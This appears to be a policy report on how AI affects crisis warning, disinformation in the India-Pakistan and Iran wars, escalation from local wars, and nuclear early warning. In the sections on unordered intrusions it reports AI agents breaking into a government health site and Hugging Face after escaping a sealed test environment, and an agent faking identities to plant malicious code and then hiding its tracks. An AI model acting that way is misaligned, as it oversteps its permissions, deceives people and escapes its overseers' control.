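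Buying models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The study did not test forecasts of war, so the danger to crisis warning is still an inference, but it is plausible because developers train their models on much of the same text.

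The war with Iran offered a small example of many people relying on one faulty source. TechBriefly (2026), summarising work by the BBC's verification team, reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, insisted that an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv was real, citing Newsweek and Reuters. Users who turned to Grok to check the video would have had the false claim confirmed.

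Human analysts also share errors, as American and British intelligence agencies did when they misjudged Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Governments also hold different secret information, so two of them could give the same model different evidence and get different answers. The risk of relying on the same model is greatest for smaller states with little intelligence of their own, and for any government that lets its regional experts go because the model seems good enough.

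### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Even a perfect model depends on accurate information. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Joel Brenner, a lawyer and former American counterintelligence chief, argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not end strategic surprise, partly because the necessary data are often missing, corrupted or faked by an adversary. The India-Pakistan conflict shows how much false material a crisis can now produce, and how hard it is to tell what difference that material made.

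On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing them. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a "false flag", meaning that India had staged it as a pretext. Within two days India had suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan had said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

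On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Two were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, which India had not struck since the 1971 war. India avoided Pakistani military targets and called the strikes non-escalatory. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 40 civilians and that its forces had shot down six Indian jets. The Stimson Center finds evidence for up to four of those losses. Drone, missile and artillery attacks followed. In the early hours of 10 May India hit 11 Pakistani airbases, and Pakistan attacked several Indian bases. That afternoon, after urgent American diplomacy, the two armies' heads of operations agreed a ceasefire by telephone. Probably fewer than 200 people had died.

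False reports spread throughout the conflict between India and Pakistan. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. The most common fake on both sides was old footage with a new caption. Several Indian news outlets used a photograph of a 2023 naval drill as evidence of an attack on the port of Karachi, and an Indian cabinet minister shared it. A clip from a flight simulator, presented as footage of Pakistani jets being shot down, got 2.2 million views. Indian channels also falsely reported a coup in Pakistan and the fall of Islamabad.

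AI-generated fakes were less common than old or unrelated material, but they included some of the most popular fakes. An AI-generated image of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins got 9.6 million views. Pakistani accounts posted AI-generated pictures of a female Indian pilot in captivity, although Pakistan had not captured her. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published 101 fact-checks in May, 69 of them about the conflict. About 64 percent of the 101 concerned old or unrelated material, and only 13 concerned AI.

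Khan, Raj and Khan searched X for falsehoods that fact-checkers had already identified. Even so, only 73 of the 437 misleading posts they examined carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. Because the researchers searched for known falsehoods, the sample cannot show how much of the discussion on X was false.

There are signs that some people believed what they saw, though view counts cannot show how many. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* reports that a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, reached prime-time television debates before anyone exposed it. In it, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Neog recalls a panicked message from a friend in the Indian city of Jammu during a blackout. Local WhatsApp groups were urging people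 to hoard supplies, though there was no shortage of food or fuel.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, also repeated a fake, perhaps unknowingly. In the Senate on 15 May, he quoted the Daily Telegraph as calling his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo Fact Check found that the newspaper had printed no such article. The supposed front page, apparently made with AI, misspelt "Air Force" as "Aur Force". But the fighting had ended five days earlier, and Dar was using the page to boast about Pakistan's performance, not to decide what to do next.

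There is much less evidence that fakes changed official decisions. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries and concluded that most of the escalation was deliberate. In her chronology, she attributes the main moves to military strikes, intelligence and phone calls. On 9 May, for instance, the United States received intelligence suggesting that India had fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan. Some in the Trump administration feared nuclear escalation, and Vice President JD Vance called Prime Minister Narendra Modi to urge direct talks with Pakistan.

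The clearest official decision linked to the information war was about access to X. Pakistan appears to have lifted its long ban on the platform on the day of the first Indian strikes, according to an AFP analysis in Arab News, *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*. A Pakistani broadcaster said the aim was to counter India's account of events.

Fakes may still have influenced the use of force. The interviewees were not the leaders who gave the orders, and leaders have little reason to admit that a fake fooled them. False news of victories could also have made it harder for both governments to stop. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that crises give governments reasons to claim victories and hide losses, so officials may add to the confusion as well as suffer from it. But real statements could be at least as confusing as fakes. On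 the morning of 10 May, reports citing Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister denied it a few hours later, and even a perfect deepfake detector would not have helped an analyst decide which statement to believe.

The false reports could also mislead forecasters long after the ceasefire. Indian channels reported a suicide bombing in Rajouri that the authorities never confirmed, and identified a seminary teacher killed by shelling as a terrorist. A program that turned news reports directly into conflict data could record a bombing that never happened and count a civilian as a militant. Careful researchers can correct many such errors later, but a system that forecasts from today's news has to use the reports before they are corrected.

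### The war with Iran

AI-made fakes were more prominent in the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. UNB's *AI-generated Iran war videos* reports estimates that fabricated and manipulated material about the war drew hundreds of millions of views. Some of it came from governments. *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation about the Iran war*, an Associated Press article in The Journal, traced the spread of an AI-generated video of a burning tower in Bahrain to accounts associated with the Iranian government. The video exaggerated a real attack, in which Iranian missiles hit buildings in Bahrain. Other people posted fakes to earn money from clicks.

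A fabricated satellite image may matter more for crisis warning than a fabricated picture of a burning tower, because analysts rely on satellite images to check other claims. One fabricated satellite image that circulated in March supposedly showed a radar site in Qatar. According to TechBriefly, its maker had altered a genuine February 2025 image of an American naval base in Bahrain. Google's SynthID tool, which looks for a hidden watermark, identified the picture as the product of a Google AI system. The tool cannot identify AI-generated pictures that lack this watermark.

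The fakes fooled some officials, at least briefly. The governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, shared a clip from the video game War Thunder as if it were real combat, then deleted it. The known official responses to the fakes focused on social media. X said it would stop paying accounts that posted AI-generated war footage without a label, and British members of parliament challenged the platforms over their failures. As in South Asia, there is no public evidence that a fake caused a strike.

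EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes how many people also dismissed real images as fake. This had happened in the shorter war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, found that some users had shared an authentic photograph of a body in Tehran and wrongly said it was taken in Syria.

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular airbase has been attacked. Pictures of it burning would appear 90 percent of the time if it had been attacked and 1 percent of the time if it had not. Seeing such a picture should raise her estimate to 91 percent. If fakes become so common that similar pictures appear 45 percent of the time without an attack, the same picture should raise her estimate to only 18 percent. Even though she reasons correctly, the pictures are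 now much less useful to her as a warning.

### How well people and software spot fakes

In experiments, people are barely better than chance at recognising synthetic media. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people judged 55.5 percent of items correctly, with a margin of error from 49 to 62 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy averaged 57 percent for video, 53 percent for images and 62 percent for audio. Training and other aids raised accuracy to about 65 percent.

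Deepfake detection software has the same weakness as conflict models, because developers train it on old fakes while criminals and propagandists use new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and other real settings. On a standard measure of how well they separate fakes from genuine items, freely available detectors scored 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic experts.

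In experiments with 15,016 participants, Groh and colleagues (2022) found that seeing a deepfake detector's prediction made people more accurate overall, but often made them less accurate when the prediction was wrong. This is an example of automation bias in a low-stakes setting.

These experiments probably make the task look harder than it is for a government. Participants usually saw an isolated clip, whereas an intelligence analyst can ask where it came from, compare it with other footage and wait for a second source. But image generators have improved since the experiments, and in a fast-moving crisis the analyst may have to brief a minister before the second source arrives.

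### Secret sources and old rumours

The best reason to doubt that fakes will start a war is that governments have satellites, intercepted communications and spies, and do not choose bombing targets from social media posts. The events of May 2025 support this, since the American intervention followed an intelligence report. False reports in wartime are also very old. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that earlier wars in Armenia, Ukraine and Gaza had plenty of recycled images, fake live streams and video game clips.

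Secret sources are sometimes wrong. In August 1964 American naval sensors and misread intercepts suggested that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack never happened, but within days Congress had authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Vietnam. Officials also sometimes react to false stories online. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a made-up story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Neither mistake required AI, but AI makes it easier to produce a convincing story with matching photographs, audio and documents.

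Fakes are probably most dangerous in the first hours of a crisis, before secret sources have reported, and for governments whose secret sources are poor. A fake that matches what leaders already fear is also more dangerous than an absurd one. South Asian Voices considers false news especially destabilising between India and Pakistan because each expected the worst of the other.

### Planning without a forecast

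Governments can prepare for crises they cannot predict, and *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that they should do so for crises caused by AI. The two RAND researchers say American officials could foresee many of the forces behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But they say these officials mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces might take, and then had to rethink their strategies in a hurry. Since nobody knows how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want officials to work out their choices in advance, whether or not they expect dramatic progress.

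RAND has run exercises on such crises, including one about a robot uprising. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes another simulation, in which a participant complained that the government had no plan or manual for any of the situations the teams faced.

Nobody can write a plan for every imaginable crisis, and planning for the worst can make it more likely if a rival sees the preparations as hostile. The case for preparing is strongest for measures that are cheap, threaten no one and would help in almost any crisis, such as a reliable way to reach the other side. On the morning of 10 May 2025, Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting and did not pick up, and the two did not speak until four hours later.

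## How an AI accident or a local war could draw in the great powers

An AI accident or a local war could lead two great powers into a confrontation that neither planned. An AI agent might break into a rival's computers without orders, and the rival might take this for an attack. A civil war or a war between smaller states might draw in great powers on opposite sides. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, including an Australian government website, but no crisis between states followed. Local wars have drawn in great powers many times, but the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other over one. In both cases, the danger depends on whether governments can find out what happened and reduce tensions before someone retaliates, and AI could make that harder.

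### What the victim of an unordered intrusion cannot know

The victim of an intrusion has to notice it, trace it, judge whether anyone ordered it and choose a response.

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved files that were not public, and Australia's government did not notice. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back through billions of its agents' test and training runs. It told the Australians on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody picked up the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September and the public on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare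 breach* reconstructs these events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that Australia might not have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Governments can also suspect an attack when a machine has broken down. In November 2026 a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the United States, delaying or cancelling about 7,000 of them. Rediff's *FAA Outage* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, saw no sign of a cyberattack or rogue AI but would not rule anything out. He then told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mullin himself was 98 percent certain that there had been no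 cyberattack, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The Federal Aviation Administration blamed the hardware and switched off its new routers, according to Lichtenberg's *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware* (2026).

Mullin's first reasons for doubting an attack were that nobody had claimed responsibility, there was no online chatter about one, and investigators had found no traces of an intruder. But if an AI agent acts on its own, nobody will know about the attack to claim it or discuss it, so investigators could detect it only from its traces.

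Even an AI agent's owner may not know that the agent is behind an intrusion. In July about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI spotted unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face and named itself on 21 July. If the victim had been a foreign ministry that asked Washington on 17 July whether an American company was responsible, an official could have checked with OpenAI and unknowingly given the wrong answer.

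The digital traces an AI agent leaves can also mislead investigators. The agent may run on rented servers in a third country, and people sometimes plant false clues. The Russian hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics made their malware look North Korean.

Tracing an intrusion to a country does not show that its government ordered it. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution points out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The victim might struggle to tell any of these from a deliberate attack.

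An attempt to hide an intrusion is no longer a reliable sign that a human was behind it. *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, describes a British government test from July 2026. An AI agent invented several online identities to persuade the volunteers behind a real software project to accept malicious code. When someone questioned the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The testers had not authorised any of this.

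The use of an agent also doesn't show that the intrusion was an accident. Kurir also relays a report that hackers linked to Kazakhstan used an AI agent to take more than 2,000 documents from state institutions in Tajikistan. A government could order an attack and then blame a runaway agent. Its rival would be more likely to believe the excuse if such accidents seemed plausible. They should seem plausible to Beijing, since China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026).

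The victim may have to respond before it has any of these answers. American and Chinese experts have warned, according to The Straits Times, that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, each government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. One country's defensive AI might also react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. This is expert opinion about something that has not happened, but the reasoning is sound, because a government that fears losing control of its forces has a reason not to wait for an investigation. American officials have announced plans for an incident line on AI risk (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but whoever answers a call can share only what their own side knows.

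### Why the 2026 incidents did not become crises

None of the known incidents of 2026 led to a confrontation between states. The attack on Hugging Face could hardly have caused one, because both companies were American. The Medicare breach crossed a border, but OpenAI admitted it, the United States is Australia's ally, and the damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

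Australia treated the breach as a matter between a government and a company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime, and considered referring the breach to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

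The agents also accessed some data from US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reports that agents tried and failed to get into Canadian government websites too. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents, Information Age reports. An agent looking up health spending in China or Russia could plausibly behave as the one in Australia did. Beijing or Moscow would have much less reason than Canberra to believe an emailed explanation from an American company, especially one that arrived 83 days late.

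### The record of cyberattacks

States have hacked one another for decades and have rarely gone to war over it. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011, and most of it was mild.

Even destructive cyberattacks have mostly led to limited responses. Stuxnet, malicious software that experts usually attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran appears to have responded with cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco rather than with missiles. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States publicly blamed Russia eight months later and responded with sanctions and criminal charges. NotPetya is perhaps the closest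 precedent for an AI accident, since much of the damage was to companies that Russia probably had not meant to hit, including some Russian ones.

This restraint probably has several causes. Much hacking is espionage, which states expect of one another. Victims can often repair the damage, and by the time they are sure who caused it, they may be less angry. People also seem to consider cyberattacks less serious than bombs. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Leaders sometimes use hacking to avoid violence. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes and reportedly approved a cyberattack instead.

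In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. This is the usual example of a cyberattack provoking armed force, but it is a weak one because the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

However, most of the cyberattacks on record were ones the victims could tolerate. No publicly known cyberattack has disabled a nuclear-armed state's command system or killed large numbers of people. Governments chose most of the targets and probably avoided those most likely to provoke a war. An AI agent acting without orders may not avoid them. It could enter a military network simply because the network held information it was looking for.

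An accident could also happen during a crisis and be blamed on an adversary. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Some American officials suspected Iraq. Investigators took weeks to find that the intruders were two teenagers in California and another in Israel, with no government behind them. The United States did not strike Iraq over the intrusions in the meantime.

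Past accidents are therefore a less reliable guide to accidents involving autonomous agents, but still a useful one. Most of these accidents will probably end as the Medicare breach did, with complaints and new rules. The worrying case is an intrusion into military or nuclear systems during a crisis, and there is very little evidence about that from past accidents.

### Two routes from a local war

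*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) presents a model of how local wars could lead to a great-power war. Local wars here are civil wars, proxy wars and any other conflict in which great powers are not fighting each other.

In the direct route, great powers back opposite sides in a local war and end up fighting each other:

Risk = rate of local wars × involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

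Involvement is the chance that great powers join on opposing sides. Escalation is the chance that this creates pressure towards a direct clash, and de-escalation is the chance that leaders defuse it. Because the formula starts with how often local wars happen, it gives an expected number of great-power wars over a period, although Kempkey and colleagues call the result a probability. Dropping the first term gives the chance that a single local war that has already begun leads to a great-power war.

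This could happen, for example, at Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where Chinese vessels confront those of the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States. In Sudan's civil war, at least six outside states support one side or the other.

AI could affect every part of this route. Cheap autonomous weapons make it easier for a great power to help a proxy. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's forces for its target, and faster fighting leaves leaders less time to think. AI-generated disinformation could make it harder to negotiate a way out, although better warning and communication tools could make it easier. Kempkey and colleagues think involvement and escalation will likely rise as AI advances, but they are less sure that de-escalation will become harder. They judge only the direction of these changes, and they say the total effect of this route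 may be small.

In the indirect route, local wars make relations between the great powers worse in general:

Risk = instability effect × baseline crisis rate × chance that a crisis becomes war

The instability effect is a multiplier, and a value of 1 means that local wars make no difference. The baseline crisis rate is how often great powers would confront each other without that effect. If the baseline rate and the chance of war implied a 0.5 percent risk in a given year, an instability effect of 1.2 would raise the risk to 0.6 percent.

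Local wars can draw in the great powers by shifting alliances, as when three military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. AI plays a part in these wars mainly through disinformation and weapons testing. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, scans drone footage and picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues consider it almost certain that local wars speed up the spread of military AI, but they leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely. It might not, because cheap drones have made large armoured attacks in Ukraine ruinously expensive, and weapons that favour the defender tend to make war less tempting.

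### Putting numbers into the model

The paper gives historical figures for some of the model's inputs, though none measures exactly the right quantity. The paper does not calculate an overall risk.

| Input | Figure in the paper | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 23–30%, or about 75% | How often allies kept their promises: the low range counts all treaty obligations, the high figure only specific military commitments |
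| Escalation | 41.4% | Failures in 58 cases where great powers tried to deter attacks on allies |
| De-escalation | None | – |
| Baseline crisis rate | 512 crises, 1918–2021 | International crises of all kinds, not just those between great powers |
| Chance that a crisis becomes war | 1,152 of more than 20,000 missile alerts, 1977–1985 | How often an American missile alert went on to a second stage of checks, not how often a crisis led to war |
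| Instability effect | None | – |

If a local war has begun and the involvement rate is 30 percent, the chance that great powers join on opposite sides and come under pressure to fight each other is 0.30 × 0.414, or about 12 percent. There is no figure for how often leaders defuse these confrontations. If they defuse nine out of ten, the chance of a great-power war is 0.12 × 0.10, or about 1.2 percent. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

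| Confrontations defused (assumed) | Involvement 23% | Involvement 30% | Involvement 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Moving from the lowest rate of foreign involvement to the highest roughly triples the risk, while reducing the share of confrontations that leaders defuse from 99 to 90 percent multiplies it by ten. A small decline in leaders' ability to defuse confrontations could therefore matter more than a large rise in foreign involvement.

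The figures in the table are probably too high. The 41.4 percent is the share of cases in which a great power failed to deter an attack on its ally, which is much less serious than a war between the two great powers. The cases were also unusually dangerous, because someone was already threatening an attack. And the model includes involvement only as a step towards war, although it can also help to end fighting, as American diplomacy did between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

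### What the Cold War can and cannot settle

The Cold War included dozens of proxy conflicts, and none of them led to war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was real but that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. In their model, this means escalation was high but de-escalation was higher.

For a rough estimate, suppose the superpowers backed opposite sides in 40 conflicts, each with the same 41.4 percent chance of dangerous pressure. If leaders had defused only half of the confrontations, the chance of getting through all 40 conflicts without a superpower war would have been about 1 in 10,000. If they had defused 90 percent, it would have been about 18 percent, and at 99 percent it would have been about 85 percent. The record therefore all but rules out a 50 percent rate, but it is weak evidence on whether the true rate was 90 or 99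 percent, even though the risk of war per conflict is ten times as high at 90 percent.

The count of zero also depends on not counting China as a great power during the Korean War, when American and Chinese troops fought each other for more than two years. If China counts, the record is one great-power war in 40, which would put the estimated chance of de-escalation at about 94 percent.

Kempkey and colleagues credit the Cold War's outcome partly to reliable communication channels between the superpowers, hours to decide, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. Patrons could also disown what their proxies did. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and avoided a direct clash with NATO. The most dangerous escalation came in 2022, when Russia openly sent in its own army.

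The paper argues both that AI will make support for proxies easier to deny and that autonomous weapons will make it harder to deny. Each could be true in different wars, depending on whether a rival can trace a weapon's software to the country that supplied it. Suppose a Russian-made autonomous drone hit an American warship off Sudan by mistake and killed sailors. Washington would have to work out quickly whether the local forces, Moscow or nobody had chosen the target.

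## AI in nuclear warning and crisis decisions

AI could help officers recognise a false alarm of a nuclear attack, or it could make them less likely to question one. No public evidence shows that any nuclear power relies on AI to detect such an attack or to order a response. However, armed forces use it to analyse intelligence and choose targets in conventional wars, and in a crisis that work would influence what a leader believes about a nuclear threat. A promise that a human will make the final decision therefore offers limited protection unless that person can also find out when the AI is wrong.

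### From sensor to order

Nuclear warning starts with satellites that detect the heat of missile engines. Ground radars cannot confirm a launch until minutes later, when the missiles have risen above the horizon. Computers filter the signals and estimate where the missiles will land. Officers assess whether the attack is real and brief the leader with the authority to respond. If that leader orders a launch, communications networks carry the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

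Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, sensors, networks and procedures used in nuclear warning and decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone. Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, warns that a huge number of ordinary sensors and intelligence networks also feed into the nuclear system, and that few studies have tried to cover them all.

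Cold War automation extended to launch orders. The American system needed a person to start it but delivered the order to commanders in the field automatically. The Soviet system, Perimeter, went further, though Horowitz notes disagreement about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to most accounts, Perimeter would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If no answer came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States.

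A false detection during a communications failure could look like a successful attack on Moscow. Perimeter's defenders argue that it made hasty decisions less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation even after his own death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is reasonable, but the argument depends entirely on reliable detection.

In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, with people keeping the authority. These statements can both be true if AI only helps to prepare decisions, but preparing a decision is hard to separate from making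 it. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon was bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, though nuclear uses were clearly a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

SIPRI finds that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States made this commitment jointly in November 2024. These promises mostly cover the final decision to use the weapons and do not keep AI out of the steps leading up to it.

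States have also made different choices about how much autonomy to give nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would reportedly operate autonomously once at sea, although Horowitz notes doubts about how close it is to deployment. The United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its new B-21 bomber. The general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions.

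### The alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow for the Oko satellites. A siren went off and his screen showed a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating, but Petrov correctly dismissed it as a false alarm. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

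Petrov expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He was also an engineer who knew that Oko was new and had faults. So he reported a malfunction and waited, and the ground radars never picked up any missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had looked like rocket engines because of how it lined up with the satellites' orbit.

Even if he had passed the alarm on, war would not have been certain, since his superiors could also have waited for the radars. But they would have had a confirmed alarm and only minutes to decide.

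A modern image classifier might well have done better than Oko. Satellites record sunlit clouds every day, so engineers could train it on an enormous number of harmless reflections. They also have recordings of real launches from missile tests, space flights and conventional wars. For a nuclear attack they would have only simulations, which contain only what their designers thought of. Oko's designers had not allowed for the alignment of sun, cloud and orbit that caused its false alarm. A classifier trained on their simulations could have made the same mistake and given it the same high reliability rating.

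Petrov's best argument against the alarm was that an American president was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. A classifier that examines only heat signatures cannot take this into account. Engineers could add a program that does, but they would have to specify how an enemy would attack, and they might be wrong. For example, a small first salvo could be an attempt to kill the leadership before the main attack.

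Near misses like Petrov's seem useful as training data, but governments keep many of them secret. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that an AI system trained on the known cases could therefore give biased advice, and that its users might not realise how much was missing.

### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Bayes' rule applies to alarms as it does to forecasts of war, and is easiest to use here in the form of odds:

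odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an alarm is during an attack than when there is no attack. A hypothetical warning system that detects nearly every attack and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months, has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

In calm times, the odds that an attack will begin in a given hour might be 1 to 1,000,000, or just under 1 percent a year. An alarm that multiplies those odds by 10,000 raises them to 1 to 100, so an officer who calls it false will almost certainly be right. In a severe crisis, the odds might start at 1 to 1,000, or about 2 percent a day, and the same alarm would raise them to 10 to 1, a 91 percent chance that the attack is real. A leader who launched at those odds would still start a nuclear war by mistake about once in 11 times.

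Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles. By the same arithmetic, if a false alarm is 100 times as likely as a real attack to show only five, that evidence changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of an attack to 10 to 1 against.

False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because conventional missiles might be in the air and an adversary or a third party might try to fool the sensors. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the odds that an alarm signaled a real attack would be even instead of 10 to 1 in favor. Peacetime tests of the system would not reveal this increase in false alarms.

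Militaries look for confirmation of a missile warning from a second kind of sensor. The United States compares infrared satellites with radar, because clouds that cause a false reading in one are unlikely to affect the other. This helped on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on live American warning computers and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

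AI could weaken the protection that separate satellite and radar sensors provide against false alarms if a single model interprets the data from both. Suppose each channel gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will give one in the same hour once in 100 million hours on average. If one model reads both, and half of its false alarms on the satellite data coincide with false alarms on the radar data, this will happen once in 20,000 hours.

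| Evidence | Odds of attack in calm times | Odds of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| One alarm | 1 to 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 100 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| Two alarms read by one model | 1 to 50 | 20 to 1 |

In calm times, two alarms would make an attack almost certain if they were independent, but if both came from one model, they would still most likely be false. An officer would see the same thing on the screen in either case. A second model might make the same errors as the first, since language models often share errors. It would be safer to keep at least one channel that people can read without the model.

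### How far people trust the machine

Independent evidence helps officers only if they are willing to doubt the machine. People with automation bias may follow its wrong advice or miss something because it raised no alarm. In 2003, errors in the automatic identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents possible.

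People can also reject good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this.

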